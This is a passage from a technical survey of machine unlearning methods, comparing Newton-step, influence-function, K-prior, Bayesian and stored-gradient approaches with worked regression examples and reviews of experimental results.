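Both curvature formulas use the forget set's gradient in place of the retain set's, which works only if the old weights are at a minimum. If training had stopped at 1.2 in the three-point regression, the Newton step would end at 11/15, as the K-prior did. A developer who is able to make a pass through the retain set can avoid this error by computing its gradient directly. That gradient is 2.2 here, and the step then reaches 5/6.

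The Hessian must also be invertible. Suppose a feature occurs only in the removed example and the objective has no penalty on large weights. The loss on the remaining data then has zero curvature along that feature's weight, and the Newton step would divide by zero. A penalty fixes this by adding some curvature in every direction. λ² appears in the denominator of Guo and colleagues' bound because a weak penalty adds little curvature and so allows long steps, which have large errors.

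If the loss is not convex, the curvature can be negative in some directions, and a Newton step along those directions moves toward a maximum. Koh and Liang correct this with *damping*, which adds a positive constant to the diagonal of the Hessian. Damping shortens the step, so it can leave some of the removed data's influence in the model. In the regression, adding 1 to the remaining-data Hessian changes it from 6 to 7 and gives 44/49 again. Damping also doesn't identify which of many minima retraining would have reached. Guo and colleagues do not offer a certificate for non-convex losses.

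Unless the loss is squared error, the forget set must be small enough that the curvature at the old weights still describes the loss at the new ones. For a larger forget set, the developer can take several Newton steps, but each requires a new Hessian. The loss also has to be smooth. When Koh and Liang used a loss with a sharp corner, the influence function considerably overestimated the effect of removal until they smoothed the corner.

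### Approximations for deep networks

Storing a Hessian with a trillion entries takes about four terabytes at four bytes per entry, and inverting it is far harder. Koh and Liang avoid both by solving Hx = g, where g is a gradient, through repeated multiplication of the Hessian H by vectors. Each multiplication takes about as much work as computing a gradient and doesn't require storing H. In a small image network with 2,616 weights, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. But they measured the actual changes by removing an example and continuing to train from the old weights, so the result is weaker evidence about a network retrained from scratch, which could end up with very different weights.

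Several methods simplify the Hessian further. *Fisher scrubbing* replaces it with the Fisher information matrix, which averages the product of each example's gradient with itself. This matrix never has negative curvature, and storing its diagonal takes only one number per weight. The method then adds random noise to the weights, with less noise where the remaining data's loss is steep and more where it is flat. The noise is meant to hide traces of the forget set while doing little harm to other predictions. But the diagonal ignores interactions between weights, so the combined noise can be harmful even when the noise in each weight looks harmless on its own.

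L-CODEC, which Mehta and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies the Newton step to only a subset of the weights, chosen for each removal. This makes the Hessian small enough to invert, but the removed example's influence on the other weights remains. The update can also reduce accuracy. *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that using L-CODEC to remove 0.5% of the training data from a logistic regression on handwritten digits lowered accuracy by more than 10%.

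*Selective synaptic dampening* (SSD), by Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, does not solve for new weights at all. It measures each weight's importance by its average squared gradient, once on all the training data and once on the forget set. If a weight's importance to the forget set is more than α times its importance to all the data, SSD multiplies that weight by

λ × (importance to all the data) / (importance to the forget set),

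or leaves it unchanged if this number is above 1. The developer chooses α and λ, which here is unrelated to the penalty. In the three-point regression, the two importances are 143/49 and 361/49. With α = λ = 1, the weight falls from 1.286 to 0.509, well past 5/6, while with α = 3 it does not change. SSD can only shrink a weight, even where retraining would have made it larger.

Liu and colleagues return to gradient ascent with an argument from *incremental learning*, the updating of a model with new examples. Adding an example whose gradient is the opposite of the removed example's should cancel the removed example's influence. The influence formula uses the same inverse Hessian for both changes, so the developer can leave it out of the comparison. Learning the imaginary example by gradient descent is then the same as gradient ascent on the removed one. Their method takes a single step that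 combines this ascent with descent on the retain set. It also penalises large gradients during the original training, so that removing outliers does less damage.

The cancellation argument is sound, but one gradient step does not fully learn an example and, like any other ascent step, it ignores curvature. If the old weights are at a minimum, the gradients on the forget and retain sets are exact opposites, so adding the descent term on the retain set only doubles the step. The term changes the step's direction only when training stopped short of a minimum, as it does in most deep networks.

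Liu and colleagues tested the method by removing a random 5% of the training images from an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. It took 19 seconds, compared with 424 for retraining, and accuracy on test images was within 0.42 points of the retrained network's. But the success rate of a membership inference attack on the forget set differed by 20.1 points between the two networks, so test accuracy alone would have made the method look much closer to retraining than it was. On a dataset of house numbers, the gap in attack success was only 3.1 points. Fisher scrubbing had a gap of 24.7 points on CIFAR-10 and took 3,078 seconds, about seven times as long as retraining.

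### Certified gradient descent and unusual data

Recent work on certificates has moved away from the Hessian. Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, analyse a simpler procedure. The developer starts from the old weights, runs gradient descent on the retain set until the weights are provably close to the minimum of the loss on that set, and then adds Gaussian noise to hide the remaining distance. The guarantee requires this loss to have a single lowest point, so it does not cover ordinary deep networks.

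For n training examples, m removed examples and d weights, the methods compare roughly as follows.

| Method | Main work for a removal | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step | nd² to form the Hessian and d³ to invert it | d² |
| Influence function by repeated multiplication | Many passes of about nd each | d |
| Fisher scrubbing, diagonal only | One gradient for each retained example, about nd | d |
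| SSD | One gradient for each removed example, about md, if the developer has stored the other importances | d |
| Liu and colleagues' single step | One pass, about nd | d |
| Gradient descent plus noise | About nd per pass, with more passes for higher precision | d |

Guo and colleagues point out that the developer can form the Hessian at training time, which leaves only the inversion for later. This helps when d is in the thousands but not when it is in the millions.

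Gradient descent works poorly when the forget set is unlike the rest of the data. Allouah and colleagues prove that a single unusual example can put the old weights so far from the retrained ones that unlearning takes longer than retraining. In the three-point regression, if the removed point is (1, y) instead of (1, 4), the original weight is (5 + y)/7, while the retrained weight is still 5/6. Once y is above about 6.7, the original weight is further from 5/6 than zero is, so it is better to start again from zero. The Newton step would still reach 5/6 at once, but only because the loss is quadratic.

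Their solution is to change the original training. For each weight, the developer discards the largest and smallest gradients in every step and averages the rest, so that a few outliers cannot change the model much. In a synthetic regression with 1,000 examples, this made unlearning up to ten times faster. However, the developer must decide in advance how many removals to prepare for, and the method also discards unusual examples that nobody will ask to remove. Pandey and colleagues also object to the underlying theory, which assumes that each example's loss has curvature between two fixed positive limits. They show that this assumption cannot hold when there are about as many weights as examples, even in penalised linear regression.

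*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) uses clipping, which limits the length of a vector, and then adds enough Gaussian noise to meet the (ε, δ) definition. The noise also erases useful information, which further training on the retain set has to restore.

These certified methods use the forget set, if at all, only to decide how much noise to add. Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Reduced (ε, δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients*, use its gradients to guide the weights as well. At each step they draw a random retained example r and a random removed example f, and move against

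∇ℓ(w, r) − ∇ℓ(w\*, r) − [ρ/(1 − ρ)] ∇ℓ(w\*, f),

where ρ is the fraction of the data to remove. At the old minimum, the retain set's and forget set's gradients cancel, so the last two terms average to zero and the whole expression averages to the ordinary retain gradient. The extra terms make individual steps less noisy, because the first two nearly cancel while w is close to w\*. Noise added at the end supplies the certificate.

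This update includes gradient ascent on the forget set, but it always computes the forget set's gradient at the old weights. The gradient therefore does not grow as the model moves, as it usually does in gradient ascent, and the process converges to the retrained minimum. In a generalized linear model, the first two terms are exactly the K-prior's prediction-matching gradient for the retained example. Van Waerebeke and colleagues prove that when the required error is small enough, their method is faster than any certified gradient method that ignores the forget set. The proof requires every example's loss to be *strongly convex*, meaning that its curvature stays above a fixed positive number, but the losses of deep networks are not strongly convex.

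## Why gradient reconstruction is inexact in deep networks

A K-prior reproduces the old training gradient exactly in a linear model because the derivative of each output with respect to the weights is a fixed list of features. In a neural network, that derivative changes as the weights change, so the last step of the proof of exactness fails.

### The residual term

Let ∇fᵢ(w) be the derivative of the network's output on example i, before h turns the output into a prediction. It takes the place of the features φᵢ. With every training input in memory, the gradient of the K-prior is

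∇K(w) = Σᵢ ∇fᵢ(w) [h(fᵢ(w)) − h(fᵢ(w\*))] + δ(w − w\*).

Khan and Swaroop add and subtract the labels, as in the linear case, and get

∇K(w) = ∇J(w) − { Σᵢ rᵢ ∇fᵢ(w) + δw\* },

where rᵢ = h(fᵢ(w\*)) − yᵢ is the original model's *residual*, its prediction error on example i. In a linear model the braces contain ∇J(w\*), which is zero. In a network they combine residuals from the old weights with derivatives from the new ones, so nothing forces them to cancel. Since ∇J(w\*) = 0 still holds, δw\* equals −Σ rᵢ ∇fᵢ(w\*), and the whole error is

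Σᵢ rᵢ [∇fᵢ(w) − ∇fᵢ(w\*)].

The error in the reconstructed gradient is zero at the old weights and usually grows as the weights move away. It stays small if the original model fits its training data closely, because the residuals are then near zero. It also stays small if the output derivatives barely change, either because the weights move little or the network is almost linear over that distance. Errors from different examples can also cancel.

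A close fit to the training data is of limited help, because it also shrinks the gradient used to remove an example. At the old weights, the gradient of the removed example's loss is rₖ ∇fₖ(w\*), where rₖ is the example's residual. If the network has memorised the example, rₖ is close to zero and the removal objective hardly moves the weights, even though a retrained network might get the example wrong.

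Some methods assume that the output derivatives are fixed. *Neural tangent kernel unlearning*, which Golatkar and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces the network with its linear approximation around the old weights, w\*. This gives a closed-form expression for a single step toward the retrained weights (*The Unseen Threat*, 2026). A K-prior would also be exact for the linearized network, but the approximation is accurate for the real network only near w\*.

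The residual term also appears in *knowledge distillation*, where a student network learns from a teacher's outputs. Khan and Swaroop point out that the term pushes the student away from examples the teacher fitted badly, and suggest that this may be why distillation often gives better models than retraining. The gain in accuracy is not an advantage for removal, which aims to match the retrained model.

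The error appears in the three-point regression if we change the model from y = wx to y = w²x, a two-layer network whose layers share one weight. With the same points and penalty, the original weight is 1.190 and the slope is 1.417. Retraining without (1, 4) gives a weight of 0.949 and a slope of 0.9. The K-prior with all three inputs in memory gives a weight of 0.961 and a slope of 0.924, which is close to the retrained result but no longer exact.

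The error is small here, even though the residuals (0.417, 0.833 and −2.583) are not, because the residuals multiplied by their inputs sum to only −0.5. These products largely cancel because every output derivative in this model is 2wx, so all the derivatives change in the same proportion when w changes. In a network with many weights, the derivatives can change in different directions, so there is less reason to expect the errors to cancel.

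The removal theorem also relied on the objective having a single minimum, which is generally not true for networks. In the example, w and −w give the same line, so retraining reaches a slope of 0.9 from either side of zero. The weight prior breaks this symmetry, so removal that starts at −1 instead of at the old weight ends at −0.808, with a slope of 0.65.

### Stale curvature in weight priors

A pure weight prior has a different fault, which already appears in logistic regression. It replaces the prediction-matching terms with a quadratic penalty,

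½ (w − w\*)ᵀ (G + δI) (w − w\*), where G = Σᵢ h′(fᵢ(w\*)) ∇fᵢ(w\*) ∇fᵢ(w\*)ᵀ.

The developer no longer has to store any inputs, but G keeps the slopes h′ and the output derivatives at their old values. If the removal makes a logistic regression unsure about an example it used to classify with 99% confidence, the stored penalty understates that example's curvature by a factor of about 25.

When Khan and Swaroop added the digit 9 to their USPS model, the weight prior did worse than the K-prior because its slopes were stale. At the fully retrained solution, the K-prior's values of h′ were close to correct for each example, while the weight prior's were often wrong. Weight priors did relatively well when the new data were a random sample of the same mix as the old. Khan and Swaroop did not test weight priors on removal, but the same reasoning suggests that removing a whole class would be harder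 for them than removing scattered examples. A developer can improve a K-prior by changing its memory, but has no comparable way to correct old errors in a weight prior.

In the model y = w²x, the curvature of the old objective falls from 34 at the original weight to about 15 at the retrained one. The weight prior's stored penalty keeps the original curvature, so it holds the weight too close to its original value. Removal with the weight prior stops at a weight of 1.018, which gives a slope of 1.036. The K-prior gives a slope of 0.924, and the correct slope is 0.9.

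*Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (2026) notes that Hessian-based methods accumulate errors when they process removal requests in sequence, because each removal changes the weights again.

### How K-priors performed on networks

Khan and Swaroop tested removal on a neural network only once. They repeated their USPS experiment, again removing every image of the digit 8, using a network with one hidden layer of 100 units. The K-prior stayed close to full retraining with a small part of the past data in memory, typically 2–5% across their adaptation tasks, and did better than replay.

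The K-prior also needed less computation. With 10% of the past data in memory, it reached 97% accuracy on the removal task after about 120,000 backward passes (each computes the gradient for one example), compared with 340,000 for replay and 1.8 million for full retraining. Starting from random weights instead of the old ones gave the same results, so the dependence on the starting point in the one-weight example did not appear here, at least in accuracy.

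The results on CIFAR-10 were weaker. Khan and Swaroop trained a convolutional network on 90% of the images, then added the other 10%. The K-prior did better than replay, but a clear gap to full training remained even with half the past data in memory. The gap narrowed when they divided the outputs of both models by a *temperature* of 5, a common way to soften predicted probabilities in distillation.

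This experiment removed no data, and neither did any in the appendix. The other CIFAR-10 tasks there change the penalty or the architecture, and the MNIST tasks, on a network with two hidden layers, add data or make one of those same changes. The experiment also can't show how much of the gap comes from the residual term, because half the past inputs were missing from memory, which causes an error even in a linear model, and Khan and Swaroop had done little tuning. The improvement from temperature doesn't mean that the gradient became more accurate, since the softened objective has a different gradient from the original loss.

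Wang and colleagues state that K-priors "cannot accurately recover gradients" in nonlinear models, especially deep ones. They also say that such methods either need strong assumptions or perform poorly on neural networks. Khan and Swaroop's derivation proves that the reconstruction is not exact, so the first claim is right in that sense. But the size of the error has to be measured, and Wang and colleagues did not measure it. They compared KGA with SISA, L-CODEC and Bad Teacher, but not with K-priors. The USPS result counts against the claim of inaccurate gradients for shallow networks. The CIFAR-10 gap is consistent with that claim for deeper networks but has other possible causes. A direct test would compare the K-prior's gradient with the true gradient throughout a removal, with every input in memory.

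### Posterior correction

Khan later put K-priors into a larger framework, *posterior correction*, which gives an exact expression for what K-priors leave out. He treats training as a search for a distribution q over the weights instead of a single setting of them. q comes from a chosen family, such as Gaussians with a fixed spread, and approximates the *posterior*, the distribution that Bayes' rule gives from the data. Training minimises the average loss under q plus the KL divergence from q to a prior.

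For a broad class of families, the solution is a product with one factor per example:

q_old(w) ∝ Πᵢ exp(−sᵢ(w)),

where i = 0 stands for the prior. The function sᵢ, called a *site*, is example i's stored contribution, a simplified substitute for its loss. For a Gaussian with a fixed spread, the site is a linear function whose slope is the average gradient of the example's loss under q_old. If the Gaussian's spread can vary in every direction, the site also has a curvature.

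After the removal of example k, the correct new distribution is the one that minimises

KL(q ‖ q_old) − E_q[sₖ] + Σ E_q[ℓᵢ − sᵢ], with the sum over all i except k,

where E_q is the average under q. The first term keeps the new distribution near the old one, and the second takes out the removed example's stored contribution. The sum is the correction. It is needed because the other sites describe their losses around the old distribution, and those descriptions become less accurate as the distribution moves.

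The expression is also exact for deep networks, but only because it restates the retraining objective. Computing the full correction requires all the remaining data. The expression is useful because it shows what each approximate method leaves out to reduce computation.

Suppose q is a Gaussian with a fixed spread and the developer ignores the correction. The centre of the distribution then moves from w\* to

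w\* + ∇ℓₖ(w\*),

which is a gradient ascent step with a learning rate of 1. If the developer instead replaces each remaining loss with its quadratic approximation at w\*, the result is w\* + H_R⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ(w\*). Khan calls this the influence function. It uses the Hessian of the remaining data, so it is the Newton step of the previous section.

K-priors come from the same fixed-spread Gaussian but use the actual losses in the correction. For each remembered example, the correction works out, up to a constant and a small approximation, as

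ℓ(h(fᵢ(w\*)), h(fᵢ(w))) + rᵢ [fᵢ(w) − fᵢˡⁱⁿ(w)],

where fᵢˡⁱⁿ is the straight-line approximation of the output at w\*. The first part is prediction matching. The second is the residual times the error of the straight-line approximation, and it vanishes in a linear model. In a network its gradient is rᵢ [∇fᵢ(w) − ∇fᵢ(w\*)], which is exactly what the K-prior's gradient lacks, so adding it for every training example makes the reconstruction exact again.

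The model y = w²x shows how much each treatment of the correction matters.

| Treatment of the correction | Weight after removal | Slope of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored (gradient step) | −4.959 | 24.6 |
| Quadratic approximation (Newton step) | 1.007 | 1.013 |
| Prediction matching (K-prior, all inputs) | 0.961 | 0.924 |
| Prediction matching plus the residual part | 0.949 | 0.9 |
| Retraining | 0.949 | 0.9 |

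The residual part requires the true labels, or at least the stored residuals, and an ordinary K-prior needs neither. As a compromise, Khan proposes keeping a limited memory of the examples with large residuals, together with their labels, for replay and using prediction matching for the others. Khan reports that Daxberger and colleagues got good improvements on ImageNet with a similar memory, though in continual learning rather than removal.

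The other way to reduce the correction is to choose a more flexible distribution, such as a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, but for a network with millions of weights that matrix is too large to store.

### Dividing out the removed data

With an exact posterior, removal takes one line. If the examples are independent given the weights, Bayes' rule gives

p(w | retain set) ∝ p(w | all data) / p(forget set | w).

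Training multiplied the removed data's likelihood into the posterior, so dividing by that likelihood takes it out. Montcho and colleagues prove that, under a standard way of counting information, this is the only rule that deletes the data without losing or adding other information. They extend the result to models trained with a general loss instead of a likelihood, using rules that trade off the removed loss against a penalty for moving away from the current distribution. They require that deleting data in successive steps give the same result as deleting it together, and KL divergence is the only penalty in a broad class that satisfies this. Requiring that deleting all the data restore the prior then fixes the penalty's strength.

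For most models nobody can compute the exact posterior, so developers use *variational inference*, which looks for the closest distribution within a manageable family. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2020), in *Variational Bayesian Unlearning*, applied this to removal. They minimise

E_q[log p(forget set | w)] + KL(q ‖ p(w | all data)).

The objective has two terms. The first lowers the probability that the model gives to the removed data, and the second limits how far the distribution moves. Minimising their sum is provably the same as minimising the KL divergence from q to the retrained posterior. Montcho and colleagues derive the same objective from their deletion rule.

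Both results assume that the posterior on all the data is exact. In practice the developer has only an approximation, and dividing an approximation by a likelihood can give something that isn't a valid distribution. In the model y = w²x, the true posterior falls off like exp(−3w⁴) for large weights, and dividing by the likelihood of (1, 4) leaves exp(−2.5w⁴), which is a valid distribution. The commonly used *Laplace approximation* replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weight. For large weights, a Gaussian falls off more slowly than the likelihood, which falls off like exp(−0.5w⁴), so dividing the Gaussian by the likelihood gives a function that grows without limit and has an infinite integral.

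In *Challenges and Pitfalls of Bayesian Unlearning*, Rawat, Requeima and colleagues (2022) describe this failure and a less obvious one, in which the division gives a valid distribution that is not the retrained posterior. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 units on 300 points from a noisy sine wave, then tried to remove the middle 200 using the Laplace approximation and variational inference. Both methods were very sensitive to a setting that balances forgetting against staying near the old posterior. A high value changed the model little, while a very low one drove down the probability of the removed points. In one variational run, the predictions moved away from a cluster of points that the model was supposed to keep. Smaller removals might go better, since this one took out two thirds of the data, all from one region.

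Variational approximations are least accurate for weights to which they assign little probability, because they tend to underestimate the spread and training rarely samples those weights. Nguyen and colleagues had already proposed two remedies. The first ignores the removed data's likelihood wherever the old distribution is below a fraction λ of its peak. Setting λ to 1 leaves the old distribution unchanged, while setting it to 0 applies the division everywhere. The second reverses the order of the KL divergence, so the method samples weights from the old distribution and seldom reaches the unreliable regions.

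The reversed version was more robust. Nguyen and colleagues trained a sparse Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that summarises its data at a few chosen inputs, on about 2 million flights and then removed 100,000 of them. The KL divergence to the retrained posterior was 4,344 before removal. With λ = 10⁻¹³, it fell to 1,943 with the original order and to 367 with the reversed order.

Their test on a neural network is weaker evidence about deep learning, because only the 650 weights that feed the output layer had a distribution. The network had three hidden layers and classified images of clothing. Its other weights stayed fixed during both unlearning and retraining, so the test was of logistic regression on fixed features. After 10,000 random images out of 60,000 were removed, the reversed method with λ = 0 gave the same predictions as the retrained model on 99.34% of test images. But it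 also agreed with the original model on 99.22%, so the test could barely distinguish removal from doing nothing.

### What developers would have to store

Ordinary training ends with one set of weights. The methods in this section require additional information, some of which a developer has to save before any deletion request arrives.

| Method | What it requires besides the trained weights |
|---|---|
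| K-prior | Inputs in the memory set |
| K-prior plus the residual part | The same inputs and their labels or residuals |
| Laplace approximation | Curvature at the trained weights: one number per weight for the diagonal, or the full matrix |
| Variational inference with independent Gaussians | A variance for each weight, learned during training |
| Stored sites for a fixed-spread Gaussian | One gradient per training example |

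The Laplace approximation is the easiest to add to an existing model, because a developer can compute the curvature after training if the data are still available. *Laplace Redux* (2021) points out that variational methods require considerable changes to the training procedure and the architecture. Storing every site takes far more space. For 50,000 examples and a million weights, the gradients alone would fill about 200 gigabytes at four bytes per number. A developer who still has the removed example can instead recompute its gradient from the old weights. All of these methods use the removed data to subtract its loss or divide out its likelihood, so a developer who has deleted the data cannot use them without a stored substitute.

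## Recovering the removed data's gradient from stored or partial information

A developer who has already deleted the forget set can only work from information saved earlier. The first such methods recorded every training step. Newer ones save a single gradient, or estimate a large model's gradient from a small part of it.

### Subtracting or replaying stored updates

Training adds many small changes to the initial weights, so the simplest idea is to record each change and later take some of them back. Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, called this *amnesiac unlearning*. During training, the developer notes which examples were in each batch and stores the weight change Δₜ that batch t produced. Removal then gives

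new weights = w\* − Σ Δₜ, summed over the batches that contained removed data.

The developer needs the list of batches for this but not the removed examples themselves.

Subtracting a stored update can give the wrong weights because each update depends on the weights at that moment, and so on all the updates before it. For example, the three-point regression without its penalty can be trained on one point at a time, starting from a weight of 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. The outlier (1, 4) comes first and raises the weight to 0.4, then (2, 2) raises it to 0.64 and (1, 1) to 0.676. Subtracting the outlier's stored update leaves 0.276, but training on the other two points alone gives 0.46. The later steps had already shrunk the outlier's effect from 0.4 to 0.216, so subtracting the full 0.4 removes almost twice as much as it should.

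Longer training increases the error. After enough passes the weight settles, and in every further pass the outlier raises it by about 0.27 while the other two points bring it back down. Subtracting only the outlier's updates from ten such passes would lower the weight by 2.7. The error should be smaller in a network that fits the removed example closely, because the example's later updates are then near zero.

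Each stored update also contains what the model learned from the other examples in the batch. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that amnesiac unlearning damages the model more when it affects more batches or larger ones. Graves and colleagues recommend it mainly for removing a single person's record, and add some fine-tuning when it affects many batches. *Unrolling SGD* (2021) derives an error measure that a developer can compute without a retrained model, and a training loss that lowers this error in advance.

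Storing the updates also takes a lot of space. A network with a million weights, trained for 100 passes over 50,000 examples in batches of 100, is updated 50,000 times, and those updates take up about 200 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Graves and colleagues argue that this usually costs less than retraining. A developer who knows which data people might ask to remove can store only the updates from batches that contain it.

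Wu, Dobriban and Davidson (2020), in *DeltaGrad*, avoid the mistake about later updates by replaying the training run instead of subtracting from its end. The developer stores both the weights wₜ and the full gradient at every step. The replay starts from the same initial weights and uses the same batches without the removed examples. At each step it has reached some weights v, which differ slightly from wₜ, and it estimates the gradient it needs as

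∇L(retain set) at v ≈ ∇L(all data) at wₜ + B(v − wₜ) − ∇L(forget set) at v.

DeltaGrad builds B, an approximate Hessian, from earlier differences between the two runs. It computes the retain set's gradient exactly for the first few steps and at regular intervals after that. In the regression, the curvature is the same everywhere, so B becomes exact as soon as the two runs separate.

For strongly convex losses, Wu and colleagues prove that the error shrinks faster than the fraction of data removed, whereas leaving the old weights unchanged would give an error roughly proportional to that fraction. In their experiments, which included two-layer networks, DeltaGrad ran up to 6.5 times faster than retraining with almost no loss of accuracy. But it stores twice as much as amnesiac unlearning. It also needs the removed examples to compute the last term of the formula, so it does not help a developer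 who has deleted them.

### Reload: one stored gradient

Newatia and colleagues' method, *Reload*, reduces the stored information to one number per weight, so an organisation can delete the forget set immediately. They object to the usual practice of keeping it until removal is finished, because organisations often process deletion requests in batches and personal data can stay on a server for months after someone has asked for its erasure.

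Reload recovers the forget set's gradient by subtracting the retain set's gradient at the old weights from the full gradient stored when training ended. In the three-point regression, the stored gradient at 9/7 is zero and the retain set's gradient is 19/7, so the difference is −19/7, the removed point's gradient. If training had stopped at 1.2, the stored gradient would be −0.6 and the retain set's gradient 2.2, so the difference would be −2.8, again the removed point's gradient. The stored gradient adds information only in the second case, because at an exact minimum it is zero and the old weights and the retain set are enough to compute the removed point's gradient.

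Reload then takes one step of gradient ascent. It cannot take a second, because the stored gradient belongs to the old weights and is out of date as soon as they move. One step is rarely enough, so Reload next gives each weight a *knowledge value*,

(|forget-set gradient| + ε) / (|full gradient| + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It resets the weights with the lowest values to fresh starting values, in a proportion that the developer chooses. The last stage trains the network on the retain set until it converges.

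The knowledge value is based on the idea that a weight with a small forget-set gradient already fits the removed data well and so probably encodes something about it. SSD does nearly the opposite and shrinks the weights whose forget-set gradients are large. Near a minimum, the full gradient is close to zero for every weight, so Reload's ranking depends on the forget-set gradient alone. A weight that has no effect on the removed examples also has a forget-set gradient of zero, so Reload would wrongly reset it first. The final training can repair this mistake, but doing so takes extra computation.

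Newatia and colleagues tracked the three stages in an 18-layer network being made to forget the digit 8 in photographs of house numbers. After the ascent step, the network still rated 8 as the most likely label for an 8. After the reset, its predictions collapsed onto one digit, which was 2 in one run and, by coincidence, 8 in another. It separated the other digits again only after the final training, and it no longer classified anything as an 8.

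In one test on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the forget set was a random 10% of the training images. Reload's accuracy on the forget set was within 0.3 percentage points of the retrained network's. The next best method shown, SalUn, which updates only the weights most sensitive to the forget set, differed by 13.1 points even though it used the removed images. When the forget set was 100 images from a single class, Reload's gap was 3.4 points.

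The advantage was much smaller on CIFAR-10. The retrained network classified 94.4% of the removed images correctly, so even a method that forgot nothing would come close. The gap from the retrained network's accuracy was 1.8 points for Reload and 1.5 for ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set, and each took about a quarter of the retraining time. Fine-tuning also came slightly closer to the retrained network's output probabilities. Reload did better on a membership inference test, where it matched the retrained network and fine-tuning differed by 0.03. The last stage may account for most of the result on easier tasks like this one, and the recovered gradient may matter more on harder ones.

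In the version for language models, a stored gradient would be too large, so the developer asks the model about a person or subject and uses its answers in place of the removed text. The developer therefore has to know what the model should forget. Newatia and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors whose biographies a model has learned. With 1% of the authors removed, a statistical test no longer found a clear difference from a retrained model (p = 0.40, up from 0.003). The model did better on other questions than both the original and the retrained model, so it did not match retraining there. With 5% or 10% removed, the model forgot those authors, but its other abilities did not recover. Newatia and colleagues suspect the repair set, with at most 195 examples, was too small.

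The subtraction is also slightly inexact in networks with *batch normalisation*, which rescales each example using the average of its batch, so removing some examples changes the gradients of the others. Good results on an 18-layer network of this type suggest that the error is small in practice.

### Recover-to-Forget: predicting a full gradient from a partial one

For a language model with billions of weights, even one full gradient may need more memory than a developer has. In *Recover-to-Forget*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compute a much smaller gradient and train a second network to predict the rest.

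The small gradient comes from *low-rank adapters*. An adapter leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it,

W′ = W + AB,

where A has r columns and B has r rows. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and r = 8, the adapter has about 66,000 entries and W has 16.8 million. If G is the full gradient for W′, the gradients for the adapter are GBᵀ for A and AᵀG for B. Many different full gradients give the same two products, so the adapter gradient does not determine G. Whatever fills the gap has to come from regularities in the gradients of other examples.

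To remove a fact, such as the capital of France, Recover-to-Forget generates several paraphrases of a question about it (five in the main experiments) and averages the adapter gradients over them. A *decoder* network then predicts the full gradient from this average, and the method updates the model with one step along the prediction. To train the decoder, Liu and colleagues computed adapter and full gradients for 1,000 examples on a smaller *proxy* model. In the main experiments, the proxy had about 3 billion weights and the target about 7 billion, and both came from the Mistral family. Excluding the one-time training of the decoder, a removal took 2.9 seconds and 2.2 gigabytes of memory, compared with 5.8 seconds and 14.5 gigabytes for a full gradient.

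They also prove a bound on the decoder's average error on the target model, which is at most the sum of

- its average error on the proxy model;
- a measure of how much the proxy and target gradients differ in distribution;
- the average distance between the two models' true gradients for the same input.

The bound follows from the triangle inequality and holds for any decoder, so it is only informative if all three terms are small. Liu and colleagues do not measure any of them. The third term also requires a rule for matching entries, because it subtracts a gradient with 3 billion entries from one with 7 billion. The paper does not give this rule, and the decoder's prediction would need the same rule before it could update the larger model.

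On RWKU, a benchmark of real-world facts, the model stopped giving the original answer to 89.3% of the target questions after Recover-to-Forget. The figure was 84.7% after a step along the true full gradient, and 74.9% with the adapter gradients alone, even with paraphrases. Recover-to-Forget also kept more of the model's general ability than the full gradient, 95.7% against 91.1%, and led by around four points on three other benchmarks. Liu and colleagues succeeded slightly less often at teaching the removed facts back after Recover-to-Forget than after a full-gradient step.

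The decoder's gradient scores 4.6 points higher than the full gradient it imitates. A perfect imitation should score the same, so these scores don't prove that the decoder reconstructs gradients well. The paraphrases are a likely reason for the difference, because the full-gradient baseline used a single wording of each question, and going from one wording to several raised the adapter-only method from 68.2% to 74.9%. A fairer baseline would average the full gradient over the same five paraphrases.

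Success also seems to depend only loosely on the gradient's accuracy. The same target model still reached 83.8% with a decoder trained on GPT2-Medium, a much older and smaller model of a different design. This was almost as high as with the target model's own true gradient. Measuring the angle between predicted and true gradients would test the reconstruction directly.

A more basic reason for doubt is that this gradient is not the original training gradient. Liu and colleagues replace the answer in the loss with a *substitute label*, which can be a false answer or a less confident version of the true one, and train the model toward it by gradient descent. In their illustration, a model that should forget that Paris is the capital of France says "Rome" instead. This counts as a success, but nothing suggests that a model trained without the fact would say "Rome". So the method reconstructs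 a gradient, but its choice of target resembles reference matching. Its success rate measures how often the model stops giving the original answer, which doesn't establish that the training data's influence is gone.

| Method | What the developer stores before the request | Storage for a million weights and 50,000 training steps | Removed data needed at removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesiac unlearning | Weight change from each batch and a list of batches | About 200 GB | No |
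| DeltaGrad | Weights and full gradient at each step | About 400 GB | Yes |
| Reload | One gradient over all the data | 4 MB | No, except in the language-model version, which needs prompts about the target |
| Recover-to-Forget | A trained decoder | Size of the decoder | The fact to remove and a substitute answer |

### What the change in weights reveals

An accurate forget-set gradient depends on the removed data, which makes it useful to a developer but also dangerous if someone else obtains it. In the three-point regression, someone who knows the old weight 9/7, the gradient −19/7 and the removed input 1 can work out the label, because 9/7 + 19/7 = 4.

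Many unlearning methods leak information about the removed data's gradient. If removal is a small step along the forget set's gradient, the difference between the new and old weights is roughly a multiple of that gradient, mixed with some influence from the retain set. Anyone with both versions can compute this difference. Companies often keep old versions for audits or in case an update goes wrong, and a company that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies. A removal certificate like the one in Guo and colleagues' work does not prevent this leak, because it compares the altered model with a retrained one and does not cover an observer who also has the original.

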